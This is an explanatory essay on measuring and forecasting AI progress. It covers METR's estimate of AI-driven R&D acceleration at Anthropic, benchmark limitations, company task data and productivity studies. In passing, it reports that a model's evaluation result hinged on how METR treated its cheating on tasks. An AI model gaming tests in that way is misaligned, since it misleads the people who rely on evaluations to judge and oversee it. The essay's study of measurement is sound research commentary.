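AI may also speed up the research that improves it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

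The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI sped up by a factor of 1.9.

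The 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny, a little-known site, reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

A third explanation, from Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, is that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company that starts behind can speed up even if the frontier does not. The 1.4 figure may therefore be the more relevant of the two for forecasting the best model from any company.

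The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline, and METR has doubts about the slow years before 2025. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than the measured baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times falls to about 1.5 times. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

### How much of it is due to AI

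METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. At twice the earlier pace, the other 20% means Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead emphasized faster growth in spending and other inputs, which they found explains much of the acceleration. They left open how much came from AI. The two findings can both be partly true, because spending also pays for staff, data and the computing used in experiments.

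Staff opinion is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up real work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

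In a July analysis, METR (2026) estimated researchers' gains from the amount of code they produce. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI lets them produce eight times as much code. A standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, then gives

gain = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The exponent is the share of time they spent on coding. Other formulas gave 2.3 to 2.9. All of them assume AI doesn't help with the rest of the work, so the true gain could be higher. It could also be lower, because the new code may be wordier than the old. If eight times the code does only four times the work, the gain falls to 2.

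A more productive researcher also has to wait for experiments. If the same kind of formula applied, with the company's progress depending equally on researchers' output and on computing power for experiments, a 2.8-fold gain in output would speed up progress only 1.7-fold. Doubling the pace would take a fourfold gain. The 12-fold gain that staff reported would more than triple the pace, which is above METR's estimate.

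Before the METR study, Todd had also judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold acceleration for the year. According to Zvi, METR's own researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration either, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

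### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts. It said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

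Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but his agreement is only weak support for them, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and investors may like fast progress.

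However, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

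### When feedback sustains itself

An acceleration caused by AI may not sustain itself. Suppose each step forward in ability makes research 1.2 times as fast, but the next step takes 1.3 times as much research. Each step then takes 1.3 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.08, times as long as the one before, so progress slows. If the two numbers are swapped, each step takes about 8% less time than the last.

Now suppose the company also adds people and computers, so that research speeds up by another factor of 1.2 with each step. In the first case, each step then takes 1.3 ÷ (1.2 × 1.2), or about 0.90, times as long as the last. Progress accelerates, which it wouldn't do without AI's help, but it would slow down again as soon as the company stopped adding people and computers.

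METR's result is compatible with either case. Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, that alone wouldn't show whether the feedback would continue if spending stopped. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much harder each step is than the last, and the public report has little evidence on this.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, so it has little confidence in this finding. Its staff heard that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. For that to happen, the feedback would have to keep strengthening after models take over work that people still do, and one year of faster-rising scores is weak evidence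 that it will.

### Charts that wait for a release

Charts that plot models by release date show some of this progress months late. METR's study included three unreleased models, one that finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October.

Release delays can also make progress appear to speed up or slow down when its pace hasn't changed. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, each scoring five points higher than the last, and normally releases it a month later.

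| Model | Training ends | Score | Usual release | Release after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | 150 | month 1 | month 1 |
| B | month 4 | 155 | month 5 | month 5 |
| C | month 8 | 160 | month 9 | month 15 |
| D | month 12 | 165 | month 13 | month 16 |
| E | month 16 | 170 | month 17 | month 17 |

The company improves by 15 points a year throughout. If it holds back models C and D over safety concerns, the chart shows no progress for ten months and then a rise of 15 points between months 14 and 17. A forecaster who fitted a line in month 14 would see a plateau, and one who fitted a line to the last three releases would see a rate of 60 points a year.

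Early announcements cause a smaller error in the other direction. Zvi complained in *AI #192* that Google published top scores for Gemini 4 Carbon before the public could use it. A chart should therefore date all models the same way, either by announcement or by public access.

Pauses matter more now that leading developers have discussed slowing down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown. If they act on it, the trend line will flatten because of their decision, and it could steepen again just as quickly if they reverse it. Plotting models by the date their training ended would distinguish slower releases from slower progress, but only the companies have those dates.

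### Tests of judgement

Most benchmarks use tasks with answers that a program can check. METR describes its time-horizon tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work, which usually involves other people and goals that no algorithm can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

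In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks that because of these differences, we can learn almost nothing about automation from the time horizon. He quotes METR's own list of the differences: the tasks involve no other agents, seldom require using a limited resource sparingly, and rarely carry a penalty for mistakes. In real work, some mistakes, such as deleting a customer's data, can't be fixed by running the program again.

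Witkin's argument is stronger against the claim that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of work in any job than it is against the trend itself. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeeded less often on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate.

METR has since tried to test judgement directly. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, two of which differ in how success is judged. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which can be scored by time. The other used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated, so the only standard was those people's judgement.

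The November update by Kinniment and colleagues looked at abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, in one task models designed new evaluations, which METR researchers scored. Staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same summary says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two statements could both be true, since a design might meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running. If so, models have improved at this work but still fall short of what a researcher needs.

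A forecaster can't fit a line to this result, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are ranked ratings that don't show how far apart they are. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. It would help to mix in designs by human researchers, hide who wrote each one, and record the percentage the judges would use. Forecasters would then have a human baseline and a number they could track from year to year.

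If the score for judging philosophical arguments measures agreement with human raters, a model that judged better than the raters would lose points wherever it differed from them, so the test couldn't show that models are better than people at this task.

### Everyday tasks

Models also fail at work that needs much less expertise. *ShellBench* tests agents on personal tasks in a simulated setting with emails, calendars, receipts, out-of-date information and phishing attempts. Its tasks are based on over 10 million anonymised interactions. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, retelling a TechCrunch report, says leading agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of their attempts.

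The testers ran each task three times under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time in one case, and recommended duplicate or wrong bill payments 40.3% of the time in another.

An assistant that usually handles the bills correctly saves less time than its average score suggests, because someone still has to check every payment. Raising that score from 60% to 70% might save the user almost no time, while raising it from 98% to 99.9% might let the user stop checking.

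### Naam's comparison with company data

Naam makes the most specific case that benchmark trends don't carry over to real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed on tasks that their employees assign, by task length. At 80% success, he calculates a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times as long.

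Gaps of this size would matter less if they stayed constant. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 to 4.3 months, the company data would be 18 to 22 months behind the benchmark estimate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

The data deserve considerable weight because they come from real work in the field where developers most want AI to help. But the two horizons differ in several ways besides tests versus real work.

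METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled person needs to do it, but an employee who knows the company's code is much faster. Naam accepts that this difference could explain a gap of up to tenfold. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 10 leaves a 3.3-fold gap, which is less than two doublings.

Naam's larger figure is an extrapolation from the ECI, since METR has not measured the newest models in the same way. The last measured 80% horizon he cites is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The true gap is probably larger, because Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI was using by October.

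**Tasks nobody could complete.** Employees sometimes give ambiguous or impossible instructions, and the model's tools can break. Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the model has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 for each doubling of task length, as in the earlier example, this cuts the horizon by a factor of 2.2. If 15% are impossible, the factor is 5. At 20%, the model would have to succeed at every possible task, so it would have no 80% horizon.

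Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for these problems and says that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But the calculation shows that a few percentage points can change the result a lot. Comparing 50% horizons would be safer, because the same 15% of impossible tasks would shorten them by a factor of only 1.5.

**What counts as success.** An employee may reject working code because it is hard to maintain or solves the wrong problem. The company data are more realistic in this respect, and the gap reflects a weakness of the benchmark. But if an employee corrects the model halfway through and the task still counts as a success, the company figure overstates what the model can do alone.

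**Which tasks people assign.** Employees give harder tasks to better models. Suppose that in June they assign only routine one-hour tasks, and the model completes 80% of them. By October, half of the assignments are difficult, and the model completes 95% of the routine tasks and 50% of the difficult ones. Its overall success rate has fallen to 72.5%, even though the model has improved. This shift could explain at least part of the slow growth Naam finds. Benchmarks avoid the problem by keeping the tasks fixed.

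Four months is also a short period, since the benchmark trend predicts only about one doubling in that time, and OpenAI changed its method for the November update. The evidence that the gap is large is therefore much better than the evidence that it is widening. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI itself said its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so the gap's existence isn't in dispute.

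To settle the rest, a company could have METR's human testers time a random sample of its internal tasks, then give the same sample to every new model. The sample would include messy work, and its difficulty would stay the same for each model.

### What workers gain

Studies of people at work measure usefulness more directly, though they are hard to do well. In METR's first randomised trial, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects in early 2025, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

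In a February progress report, METR (2026) said its later data suggest that newer models do speed developers up. But the method had become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. If they held back the tasks on which they most wanted AI, the trial missed the largest gains. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data show.

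Surveys avoid this problem but have the first one. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. The speed estimate may be higher because people use AI for extra work that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

With one wording of the question, participants estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026, and they expected a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

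If these answers are roughly right, value grew by about half in a year, while METR's time horizon has grown about sevenfold a year since 2023. Both could be accurate, because a model may complete much longer tasks while its user still has to decide what to do, explain it and check the result. For someone who spends half the week on those things, even an AI that did the other half instantly would only double the work they finish.

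### A bend in the trend or a failing test

When scores stop following the line, the forecaster has to work out whether progress has changed or the measurement has broken down.

| Observation | More likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores level off near the maximum on one test but rise on harder ones | The test is saturated | Review the questions that models still get wrong |
| Scores level off well below the maximum on several unrelated tests, at the same cost per task | Progress has slowed | Plot the models by the date training ended |
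| An estimate changes several-fold with one scoring decision | The test is failing | Publish the result under each rule |
| The frontier stands still because companies have stopped releasing models | A pause | Have outsiders test the unreleased models |
| Scores rise, but success on a fixed sample of real work does not | The test no longer represents the work | Compare the failures on both |
| Compute stops growing, and scores slow down on old and new tests alike | A cause of progress has weakened | See whether algorithms make up the difference |

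GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of the third row. When METR (2026) tested it, the estimate depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating that it could have been evidence for either a slowdown or a sudden leap.

Claude Opus 4.6 caused a milder version of the same problem. Lee points out that its apparent jump above the trend may have been a statistical artefact, because it had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. A single result above or below the trend is therefore poor evidence that the trend has changed. Two or three successive models on the same side of the trend line, on tests still hard enough to measure them, would be much better evidence.

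OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on exam questions. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time. A base model is a language model before its later training, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. The figures are comparable only if the models are tested on the same unseen text and divide it into the same tokens. The measure also leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. If perplexity kept falling while benchmark scores stayed flat, the forecaster would know to look for the cause in the later training or the tests.
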